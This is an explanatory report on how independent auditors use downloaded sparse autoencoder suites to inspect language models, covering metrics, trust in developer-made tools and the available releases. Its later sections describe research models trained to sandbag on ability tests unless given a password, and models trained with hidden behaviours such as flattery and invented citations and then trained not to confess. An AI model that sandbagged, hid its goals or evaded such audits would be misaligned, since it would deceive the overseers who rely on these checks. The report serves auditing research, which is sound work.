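# Using sparse autoencoder suites released by developers in independent audits of AI models

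## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does an auditor do with one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of features, each of which people can try to name. Research groups began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and they hoped, among other uses, to audit models by looking inside them for habits or aims that their answers don't reveal. A single SAE covers one location in one model, so covering a whole model takes a collection of them, called a suite. Training a suite is so expensive that auditors outside the AI companies often download one that somebody else trained. The suite may come from a research group with no stake in the audit's result, or from the developer, the company that trained the model under audit.

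### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The numbers at any one point in the model are its activations, and the running list that every layer adds to is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose residual streams hold either 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per token.

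Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, because everything earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it. Errors there also seem to do more damage. In *Gemma Scope*, which describes a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing the output of a single component within a layer, although the reconstructions were roughly equally accurate. They conjecture that even a small error in the residual stream does damage because all later layers depend on it.

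An activation usually can't be read by working out what each of its 4,096 numbers stands for, because many single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the idea that a model with *n* numbers can store far more than *n* concepts, each as a direction in the *n*-dimensional space, because only a few concepts are present in any one input.

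For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model has three concepts to store. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart, one for each concept. If one concept is present, measuring the activation against each arrow gives 1 for the right arrow and −0.5 for the other two, so throwing away the negative values recovers the concept exactly. If two concepts are present together, both come out at half strength, because three arrows in two dimensions can't all be at right angles to each other. Each of the two numbers also helps to store more than one concept, so it would be hard to interpret either number on its own.

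A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions in a model's activation space that represent concepts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the method can be useful even if models don't represent concepts as directions, since a faithful and readable decomposition of the activations would still be worth having.

### The equations

Write $x$ for an activation, a list of $n$ numbers. The SAE has a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

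$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of $M$ strengths, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the $W$s and $b$s are the weights that training adjusts. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that belongs to feature $i$, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

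$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second, $S$, penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The function $\sigma$ switches most features off, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and makers usually pair it with a penalty on the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature.

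The choice of sparsity method affects the numbers an auditor sees. An L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate how strongly a feature is active, which is called shrinkage. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss for an estimate $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + f$. This is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE's estimate is half the true value, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the feature perfectly. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, and neither do Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which were trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead.

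The training loss measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input and how few features are active, but not whether a person can interpret those features. Researchers hope that readable features emerge as a by-product. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model really uses, though "feature" is the more common word.

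### One activation, rewritten

For example, if a target model's residual stream activations have 4,096 numbers each, a TopK SAE with 32,768 features has eight features for each number. Its encoder and decoder matrices each have 32,768 × 4,096 entries, or about 134 million.

At one token of one prompt, the encoder produces 32,768 raw scores. With $K = 50$, the SAE keeps the 50 largest and sets the other 32,718 to zero. The decoder then takes the 50 matching directions, each a list of 4,096 numbers, multiplies each by its strength and adds them up. The auditor gets 50 pairs of feature number and strength, for example feature 20,117 at 14.2 and feature 3,086 at 9.7 (invented values). Anyone can look up what text tends to switch on feature 20,117, which isn't possible with 4,096 raw numbers.

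With 50 active features per token, a 200-token prompt yields 10,000 such pairs, so an auditor needs some way to rank them. The 50 directions seldom add up exactly to the activation. The model still computes with the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, but no feature accounts for it.

### How makers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of active features per token. In the example, the SAE is built so that L0 is 50. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, reports that earlier work found the most readable features at L0 values between 20 and 200.

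Reconstruction error usually appears as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE with a lazy rival that always answers with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. Some papers report explained variance, which is essentially 1 − FVU.

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's skill at predicting the next token survives when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. The measure of skill is cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that really came next. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss of the untouched model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

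$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the same 0-to-1 scale under the name cross-entropy loss score.

This percentage can easily make an SAE look better than it is. If the model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 2.2 when the SAE's output replaces the activations and to 12.0 when zeros replace them, loss recovered is 98%. At a location where zeros raise the loss only to 3.0, the same 0.2 increase gives 80%. Replacing the residual stream with zeros nearly wipes out the model, so high percentages are easy to reach there. Lieberum and colleagues report the increase in loss instead.

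FVU and the loss scores can also rank reconstructions differently. Wu and Che trained a single dictionary shared by four models. For the Llama model, about 32% of the variance went unexplained and the loss rose by 0.15. For the Qwen model, 53% went unexplained, but the loss rose by only 0.05. An auditor cares about rare behaviours, which may contribute little to either number.

These scores don't measure whether the features make sense. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features assigns a separate one to every activation, reaching an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction while explaining nothing. They regard good sparsity and accuracy scores as necessary but not sufficient. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines an SAE's quality as how well its directions line up with meaningful features, which no formula measures directly.

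### An audit, step by step

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of ability, and a second team tried to find out which models did so. The second team did not use SAEs during the game because training them for every model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers tried existing SAEs on two of the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Both were further trained from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for which the interpretability company Goodfire had already published SAEs. The researchers knew by then which models were sandbagging, so the exercise is better evidence of how an audit runs than of whether it would have succeeded.

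The auditor first collects prompts on which the suspected behaviour should occur, and ordinary prompts for contrast. In this case, the two sets were ability tests and Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The auditor runs both sets through the target model, records the activations at the layer the SAE covers, and passes them through the encoder.

The researchers then ranked features by how strongly and how often they were active. The top features on Cedar and Oak included some with labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Ranking can miss relevant features, however. A feature Goodfire labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was clearly more active in Cedar during tests than on ordinary prompts, but it never reached the top of the list.

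The auditor then reads a feature's label and the passages that activate it most strongly, which appear together on a web page called a dashboard. The label usually comes from another language model, which receives passages that activate the feature and writes a short description. To score the label, makers give a language model the description and new passages and have it predict which ones will activate the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such labels are correlational because they describe the text in which a feature appears, not what changes in the model when the feature is switched off. Wu and Che therefore treat every automatic label as a hypothesis to be checked against new examples and altered prompts.

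The fourth step is to compare the suspect model with a reference model. In the sandbagging study, the most active feature in the original Llama model during the ability tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although that model was not sandbagging and had refused nothing. An auditor who found that feature in a suspect model, with no reference for comparison, could easily have taken it for proof of sandbagging. The auditing team had no access to the original model during the game, which would have made this step much harder. Wu and Che have no single clean original, so they compare the target with a panel of other companies' models. They do not treat a feature as evidence about the target merely because it is active on a suspicious prompt.

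Last, the auditor interferes with the model. To suppress feature $i$, subtract its contribution from the activation and let the model carry on; to amplify it, add more of its direction:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + \gamma\,d_i$$

Any change in the output comes from that one edit, since everything else stays the same. In a careful version of this test, Liu and Deng picked features whose weights pointed to particular output tokens and suppressed each one. As a control, they suppressed a matched feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, suppressing the chosen feature moved the score of its predicted token more than suppressing the control did. Wu and Che also require that the behaviour change steadily as the edit gets stronger and that outputs on unrelated prompts stay the same.

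Karvonen and colleagues note that a concept may be spread over many features. Suppressing one of them then removes only part of the concept, so the behaviour may persist even if the concept contributes to it. Amplifying a few features can still change the behaviour, but this shows only that they can produce it, and the model may ordinarily produce it by another route. The sandbagging researchers left both tests to future work, so their evidence is only correlational.

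### What the auditor takes on trust

Somebody who trains an SAE knows what went into it. Somebody who downloads one relies on the maker, or on third parties, for all of the following:

- The SAE weights themselves. The auditor assumes that the published files are what the described training produced and that nobody has changed them since.
- The model behind the weights. An SAE belongs to one version of one model, and the target may be another. Goodfire's SAEs were for the original Llama model, while Cedar and Oak had been through further training.
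- The training text. The dictionary covers what occurred in the text that the maker ran through the model. The SAEs of Gemma Scope performed worst on a multilingual collection, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect that their mostly English training text is the reason.
- The choice of layers and settings. The maker decides which layers get an SAE, how many features it has and how many may be active at once.
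- The published scores. In Gemma Scope, L0 and the loss figures come, unless the paper notes otherwise, from the same kind of text as the training data, which is the kind the SAEs handle best.
- The labels, along with the language model that wrote them and the passages it received.
- The website that displays the features. Most people browse Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia, a public site that other people run, and whoever runs such a site controls which passages appear beside a feature and what a search returns. The passages may not come from the target at all: the dashboard in the sandbagging study showed activations of the original Llama model.

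An auditor can check some of these items easily and others hardly at all. The auditor still controls the prompts, the ranking and the interventions.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence is usually defined by money and position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, says auditors should hold no direct financial stake in the company, avoid depending on any one client for a material share of revenue, take no payment that varies with the result, and disclose conflicts of interest. Other professions often set the revenue limit at 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though the proposal leaves open whether that threshold suits a field with so few clients. An internal audit department does not qualify as independent. The proposal also says auditors should be free to choose their own methods instead of confirming ones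 the company pre-selected. A sparse autoencoder suite released by the developer is, at least in part, a method the company selected.

It also distinguishes levels of assurance by how much the auditor relies on a company's representations, which are formal statements the auditor has not verified. At the lowest level, auditors take these largely at face value. A developer's account of how it trained its SAEs is one such representation.

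In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that money and position are too narrow a test of an auditor's independence. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. A regulator's auditor who runs the audited company's own model on the company's own logs therefore gets 0, whatever the mandate. An auditor with full access to a model's internals gets only 1 on evidence if nothing guarantees that the files are genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote the scheme for AI agents and do not discuss SAEs. They also admit that taking the lowest grade assumes that a 1 on one scale is comparable to a 1 on another. Still, the scheme is easy to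 apply to SAE suites, because a suite made by the developer is a component that the auditor and the audited system share. Where a company withholds the origin of its components, the scheme caps the grade for sharing at 1. Under that rule, an auditor with no financial tie to the developer could still get a low grade for using the developer's suite.

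## Who made the suites that auditors can download, and what do they disclose?

An auditor who wants SAEs for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, will probably start with one of five releases. Google DeepMind made two of them for Google's Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues published the first in 2024, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba also released SAEs for its own models, which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes.

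The other two releases cover Meta's Llama models, though Meta made neither. He, Shu and colleagues in Shanghai present theirs in *Llama Scope* (2024). Goodfire, whose SAEs the sandbagging researchers tried, published SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025. It describes the SAE for the larger model in *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, a model card (the information sheet that accompanies a download).

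In the table, a label such as 270M or 27B in a model's name is the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. M stands for million and B for billion.

| Suite | Maker and tie to the developer | Models and layers | Training text | Licence | Could a stranger rerun the training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Google DeepMind, part of the developer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, some layers. Base models, plus some SAEs for the 9B chat model | Google's private text | CC-BY-4.0 | No, the text is private |
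| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind, part of the developer | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, every layer, base and chat | Google's private text; for chat models, also the models' answers to public prompts | CC-BY-4.0 | Not for base models; nearly, for the chat step |
| Qwen-Scope (April to May 2026) | Alibaba's Qwen team, the developer | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B; every layer. Base models, except the 27B (chat) | Alibaba's private text | None named in the report's account of the release | No, the text is private |
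| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes; no known tie to Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer, base | SlimPajama (public) | None named in the paper's account of the release | Yes: model, text and code are public |
| Goodfire's SAEs (January 2025) | Goodfire; no known tie to Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50; Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19; both chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public) | Meta's Llama 3.3 Community License for the 70B SAE | In part: the text is public, but Goodfire points to no training code |

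### The makers and their ties

Google and Alibaba each trained both a family of models and the SAEs that outsiders use to inspect it. The first Gemma Scope paper lists ten authors, all at Google DeepMind, and the second lists six, all affiliated with Google. Alibaba credits Qwen-Scope to the Qwen team as a whole. As the models' developers, both companies could use text resembling the models' training data, which outsiders don't have. But each company also chose the layers, text and settings for its SAEs, and it has the most to lose from an unfavorable audit.

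He and colleagues list Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as their employers. None of them lists Meta, and Meta is not known to have provided funding or computing time for the work. The only visible link to Meta is its model, which anyone can download.

Goodfire has no known tie to Meta either, whether through staff, investors or computing. The podcast Cognitive Revolution reported that Goodfire had raised $7 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Goodfire raised a further $50 million in April 2025, after it released the SAEs. Goodfire wrote at the release that the same SAEs power Ember, its hosted service for examining and steering models. Early users included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Goodfire therefore has a reason to want its SAEs to look useful, but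 no obvious reason to want a Llama model to pass an audit.

### How much of each model the suites cover

A suite's coverage depends on which layers have SAEs and where in each layer they are applied. Besides the residual stream, developers often cover the outputs of a layer's two main components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Some also train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. This helps researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

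He et al. cover all four of these positions in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with one dictionary that has 8 features for every number in the activation and another that has 32. This gives 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries. He et al. call them all SAEs, although 64 are transcoders.

Gemma Scope 2 covers the same four positions at every layer of ten models. At most layers, auditors can choose only between about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and between a target L0 of 10 and 100. At four depths in each model, they can also choose a middle L0 setting and, in the residual stream, as many as a million features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the middle setting to most people who want to find features connected to a behaviour, which is an auditor's usual aim. For the 27B model, SAEs with that setting are available only at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

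Alibaba's suite covers only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. It has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, each with one SAE per layer. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. For each of these two models, Alibaba offers narrow SAEs with 50 active features per token and wide ones with 100. If the narrow and wide SAEs give different results, an auditor can't tell whether the width or the number of active features is responsible.

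Goodfire's SAEs cover one layer of each model. In Llama 3.3 70B, this is layer 50 of 80. An auditor can see what is in the residual stream at that point, but not which earlier layer put it there or what later layers do with it.

Auditors usually care most about chat models, because the public uses those. Google made a chat version of every base-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2, and Goodfire worked only with chat models. Llama Scope, most of Qwen-Scope and most of the first Gemma Scope cover base models. SAEs made for a base model may fit its chat version poorly.

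An auditor also has to check which model a set of files belongs to, because the documentation isn't always right. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the SAEs for the 4B chat model, describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model. The same card describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which span all of a model's layers, although McDougall and colleagues trained those only for the 270M and 1B models. Google probably reused text from another card. Mixing up the 270M and 4B models would do little harm, because the 4B model's activations are longer lists of numbers and the wrong SAE would fail to run. But a base model and its chat version have activations of the same length, so the wrong SAE would run without an error.

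### Training text and the chance of repeating the work

Llama Scope is the only one of the five suites whose training an outsider could rerun from start to finish. Zhengfu He and colleagues sampled text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, keeping each source's share the same. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens and excluded the activations of the special tokens that mark its beginning and end. They also give the learning rate, the method for setting the initial weights and the schedule for reducing the number of active features, and they publish their training code.

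The text Google used to train its SAEs is private. McDougall and colleagues drew theirs from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. In a table comparing suites, He and colleagues classify the first Gemma Scope's text as proprietary and trace it to the original Gemma of early 2024, one generation before the models those SAEs were built for.

Google discloses more about the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for chat models. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma chat model answer them. They then continued training the base model's SAEs on those conversations. The prompts, the Gemma models and the starting SAEs are all public, so an outsider could nearly repeat this step, although the sampled answers would differ. The resulting SAEs would still be influenced by the private text used to train the starting SAEs.

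Alibaba describes its training text only as "in-house pretraining data". The training section of *Qwen-Scope* gives a few settings but omits the learning rate and the number of tokens. The team reports discarding activations with extremely large values, which occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. The SAEs weren't trained on those activations, so an auditor shouldn't expect good reconstructions of them.

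Goodfire trained its SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots. It started from a design recipe published by the AI company Anthropic. Goodfire provides notebooks that show how to use the SAEs, but its model card doesn't link to any training code. An outsider could train similar SAEs but wouldn't know how closely they matched Goodfire's.

If an auditor searches Qwen-Scope for a feature about a minor language and finds none, the model may not represent that language distinctly, or the SAE's training text may not have included it. Only Alibaba can check how much of the language the text contained, because the text is private. An auditor could check this for an SAE trained on SlimPajama, which is public.

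### Licences and removed features

Google publishes both Gemma suites under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, even commercially, if they credit the maker. Auditors also have to accept the separate custom licence for the Gemma 2 models, since an SAE is no use without its model.

Users of Goodfire's 70B SAE must accept the Llama 3.3 Community License, which Meta wrote for the model and which includes an acceptable-use policy. He et al. and the Qwen team both call their suites open-source but don't name a licence where they describe the release, so an auditor who plans to modify and republish those SAEs should check the download for terms.

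Goodfire also removed features before publishing. The model card mentions only that it removed "toxic features", but *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, by McGrath, Balsam and colleagues at Goodfire (2024), reports that the company removed about 30% of the features in the 8B SAE and 3.5% in the 70B SAE. Those shares include dead features, which never switch on, so an outsider can't work out how many working features are gone. According to the paper, most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAE had picked up from the chat data.

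These gaps are a problem for audits because auditors are often looking for harmful behaviour. If the target model's activation points strongly in the direction of a removed feature, that feature can't appear in the auditor's ranking, and its contribution becomes part of the unexplained remainder. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features, and auditors using these SAEs to look for harmful behaviour should do so before starting.

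### What the makers say their suites are for

Google DeepMind's stated aims for its suites have moved towards auditing. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for people outside industry. In *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), Google DeepMind hoped that researchers would use the new suite to "audit and debug AI agents". It also mentioned defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), hallucinations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

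In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and treat auditing as a use that still has to be demonstrated. They list auditing games among the open problems, and ask whether SAEs can verify that a model is reasoning faithfully, planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals, and how SAEs compare with simpler methods on practical tasks. They note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and that an SAE can completely miss features that a wider one finds.

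In its other announcement, a post for fellow researchers, the team says it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hopes the suite will be useful. A team that no longer prioritizes this research may be slower to fix faults or cover new models.

Google DeepMind argues for studying larger models because some behaviours appear only at scale. Its example is C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped to find a possible cancer therapy, but it says that it did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model. Auditors of other specialised descendants of Gemma models face the same limit, because the SAEs were trained on a related model rather than the one being audited.

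Alibaba presents Qwen-Scope mainly as a tool for developers. The team wants SAEs to be a practical interface for "controlling, auditing, and improving" models, and it has used them in training its own. One demonstration resembles a small audit. A Qwen3 model, prompted in English, began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the active features, found a strongly active one for Chinese (number 6159) and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. The team chose this example for display, and anybody could see the fault in the output, so it is weaker evidence that the suite would reveal a fault nobody had noticed.

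He et al. have the modest aims of sparing other researchers from repeating the same training and giving them a "common language" for sharing results about one widely used model.

Goodfire mentions steering, better safeguards against jailbreaks, and classification (using features as detectors) as uses for SAEs. In the experience of McGrath and colleagues, narrower and sparser SAEs from around the middle of a model work better for steering, while detectors probably benefit from wider SAEs near the beginning or end. An auditor who ranks features by activity is using them as detectors, so an SAE built for steering may be a poor choice. McGrath and colleagues also say their SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because the training data was limited.

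### Neuronpedia, the site where people look features up

Neuronpedia, the public site where most people browse Gemma Scope, hosts dashboards and labels for all five releases. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its supporters include the funder Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic. None of the four makers runs it, but it has ties to them. McDougall and colleagues thank Lin and two others for building demonstrations and dashboards for the Gemma suite. SAELens, a software library for training and using SAEs, belongs to the same organisation as Neuronpedia, and its lead developer, David Chanin, publishes SAEs of his own.

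Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of data, including over 64 million features for Gemma Scope 2. Visitors can search the labels for a word or, for some models, enter a passage and see which features switch on. Entering a passage is often more useful to auditors, who can choose text that provokes the suspected behaviour. Neuronpedia doesn't offer passage search for its *Qwen3.5-27B* SAEs, which come from Qwen-Scope, so visitors have to rely on the passages it has stored. Auditors can still run the SAEs on their own computers.

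Neuronpedia generates many of the labels itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled feature 45,033 of Goodfire's 70B SAE "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" (a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees). Nobody had scored this label. The feature may respond to something those words share, or to nothing a person would recognise, and an auditor can't tell which from the label. Goodfire offers its own labels through Ember, so an auditor may find two different descriptions of one feature.

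Neuronpedia took the passages for that dashboard from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 1.3 million tokens. A feature that activates once in ten million tokens would most likely have no example there. Auditors may be looking for such rare features, because a hidden behaviour that seldom appears would probably involve features that are seldom active.

Labels can also change while the weights stay the same. Neuronpedia updated its automatic labels for the first Gemma Scope in late 2025. In January 2026, more than a month after Google released Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia was still uploading that suite's dashboards and labels. Two auditors who search the same SAEs for "deception" a few months apart could get different results, so an audit report should give the date of each label it relies on and the model that wrote it.

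### Newer models and closed models

The time between a model's release and its suite varies widely. Google published Gemma 2 in June 2024 and the first Gemma Scope about a month later, probably only possible because its researchers had the model before the public did. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and its suite followed nine months later. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, came out about three months after Meta released Llama 3.1. Goodfire had only one layer to cover and released its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B about five weeks after the model.

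As of August 2026, Google had released no suite for Gemma 4, and its documentation offered nothing newer than the one for Gemma 3. Outsiders have filled part of the gap. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin, June 2026) provides a dictionary of about 131,000 features at layer 30 of the 31B model's 60 layers. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that SAEs from Chanin's organisation for a smaller Gemma 4 base model failed on its chat version, and adapts them by training on about 25 million more tokens. For a still smaller model, *gemma-loupe* (shaw, 2026) used public web text, all in English. These outside developers have no stake in Google's reputation, but their projects cover few layers, and an auditor must rely on one person's account of how well the training went.

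Suite coverage is much thinner for the largest open-weight models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives rankings as of 19 June 2026 from Arena Text, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. The highest-ranked open-weight models in the report's list included GLM 5.1, with 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Google's suite, ranked 157th.

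In the second half of 2026, Neuronpedia listed neither DeepSeek V4 Pro nor any GLM model. It listed the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but none of the site's SAE releases was named for that model, and the site also hosts other kinds of tools, so a listed model may not have an SAE. SAEs can be trained on very large models, and by April 2025 Goodfire had posted one for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. That SAE covers only one layer, far short of a suite, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

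No public suite exists for closed models, whose weights the company keeps private. He et al. list one set of SAEs that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and another that OpenAI trained on a late layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million. Both companies published research about their SAEs but didn't release them. Releasing them wouldn't be enough, because an SAE needs the model's activations as input, and the ordinary paid service for a closed model returns only text. An auditor would need the company to provide the activations and either share its SAEs or let the auditor train new ones.

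## What have audits with downloaded suites found so far?

Researchers have tested downloaded SAEs mostly on planted behaviours. They train a model to do something and to hide it, then measure whether someone using the SAEs can work out what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count successes, which nobody can do in a real audit. But knowing what to look for easily affects how they use the SAEs.

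Most of this work uses a single SAE, which Goodfire made for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Only one experiment, on Google's Gemma models, used a suite made by the model's own developer.

### Two sandbagging models, examined after the game

In the sandbagging game, run mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, did badly on ability tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the models had the missing ability. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three did their best, but the red team could give any of the five a distracting habit, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 hours of work to examine the models, and later 80 more in which it could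 also train them. It judged one of the five correctly on its first attempt and two on its second.

After the game, the researchers used Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama model on Cedar and Oak. Sharing one SAE among models that differ by a small amount of training is common, although the fit is imperfect. They also compared their downloaded copy with the version behind Goodfire's online service and found that 50 to 80% of the strongest features on single conversations were the same. They treat this as a sign that the copy worked, but they don't explain the difference, and up to half of an auditor's shortlist could depend on which version was used.

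The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, had unusual features among their strongest on 100 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. A feature labelled "The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution" was among Cedar's ten strongest on all 100. In Oak, a feature for careful, hedged explanation was in the top ten on 99 prompts, and one labelled "The assistant should reject the user's request" was there on 60, although such requests would not normally lead to a refusal. In the original Llama model, the most frequent top-ten feature, for step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning, appeared on only 20 prompts. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an auditor could have grown suspicious from the sandbagging models' top-ten lists alone, without the original model for comparison.

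But Alpaca doesn't test ability, and the red team had trained Oak to underperform only on hacking puzzles. The features that stood out on Alpaca may simply reflect further training, which the red team had also given the three honest models. Nobody knows whether those models would have looked just as suspicious, because each came from a different original model and the researchers ran no SAEs on them. The test therefore can't show how often an auditor would have accused an honest model.

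A better test of a feature is whether it rises and falls with the behaviour. The researchers checked this for feature 17,006, the one about acknowledging potentially incorrect information, by giving the models the password. In Cedar, the feature was more active on the ability tests when the model was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. But this difference appeared only after the researchers had shifted the scores so that the models matched on ordinary prompts, and the feature's strength only weakly followed how much Cedar underperformed. In Oak, the password made no significant difference to the feature's activity. A real auditor wouldn't have the password, so they couldn't make this comparison.

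The feature about refusing an unethical request, which could have caused a false alarm in the original Llama model, was also stronger in that model than in Oak, one of the real sandbaggers. Its total activation over the test logs was about 321 in the original and 144 in Oak, though these totals are only roughly comparable because the number of logs may differ between the models. The feature wasn't among Cedar's ten strongest.

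Cedar may also have had no deliberate-failure feature for auditors to find. The red team trained it to copy a weaker model's answers, and the researchers doubt that their sandbaggers had a robust representation of themselves as underperforming on purpose. They think it plausible that methods based on a model's internals would work better on a model that had one.

To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for each sandbagger and no more than 50% for each honest model. The researchers describe the suspicious features as weak evidence, which would hardly have justified 90% credence. They remained "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been.

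### An automated auditor with Goodfire's features

Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each model was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, and one method made the behaviours much harder to uncover. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

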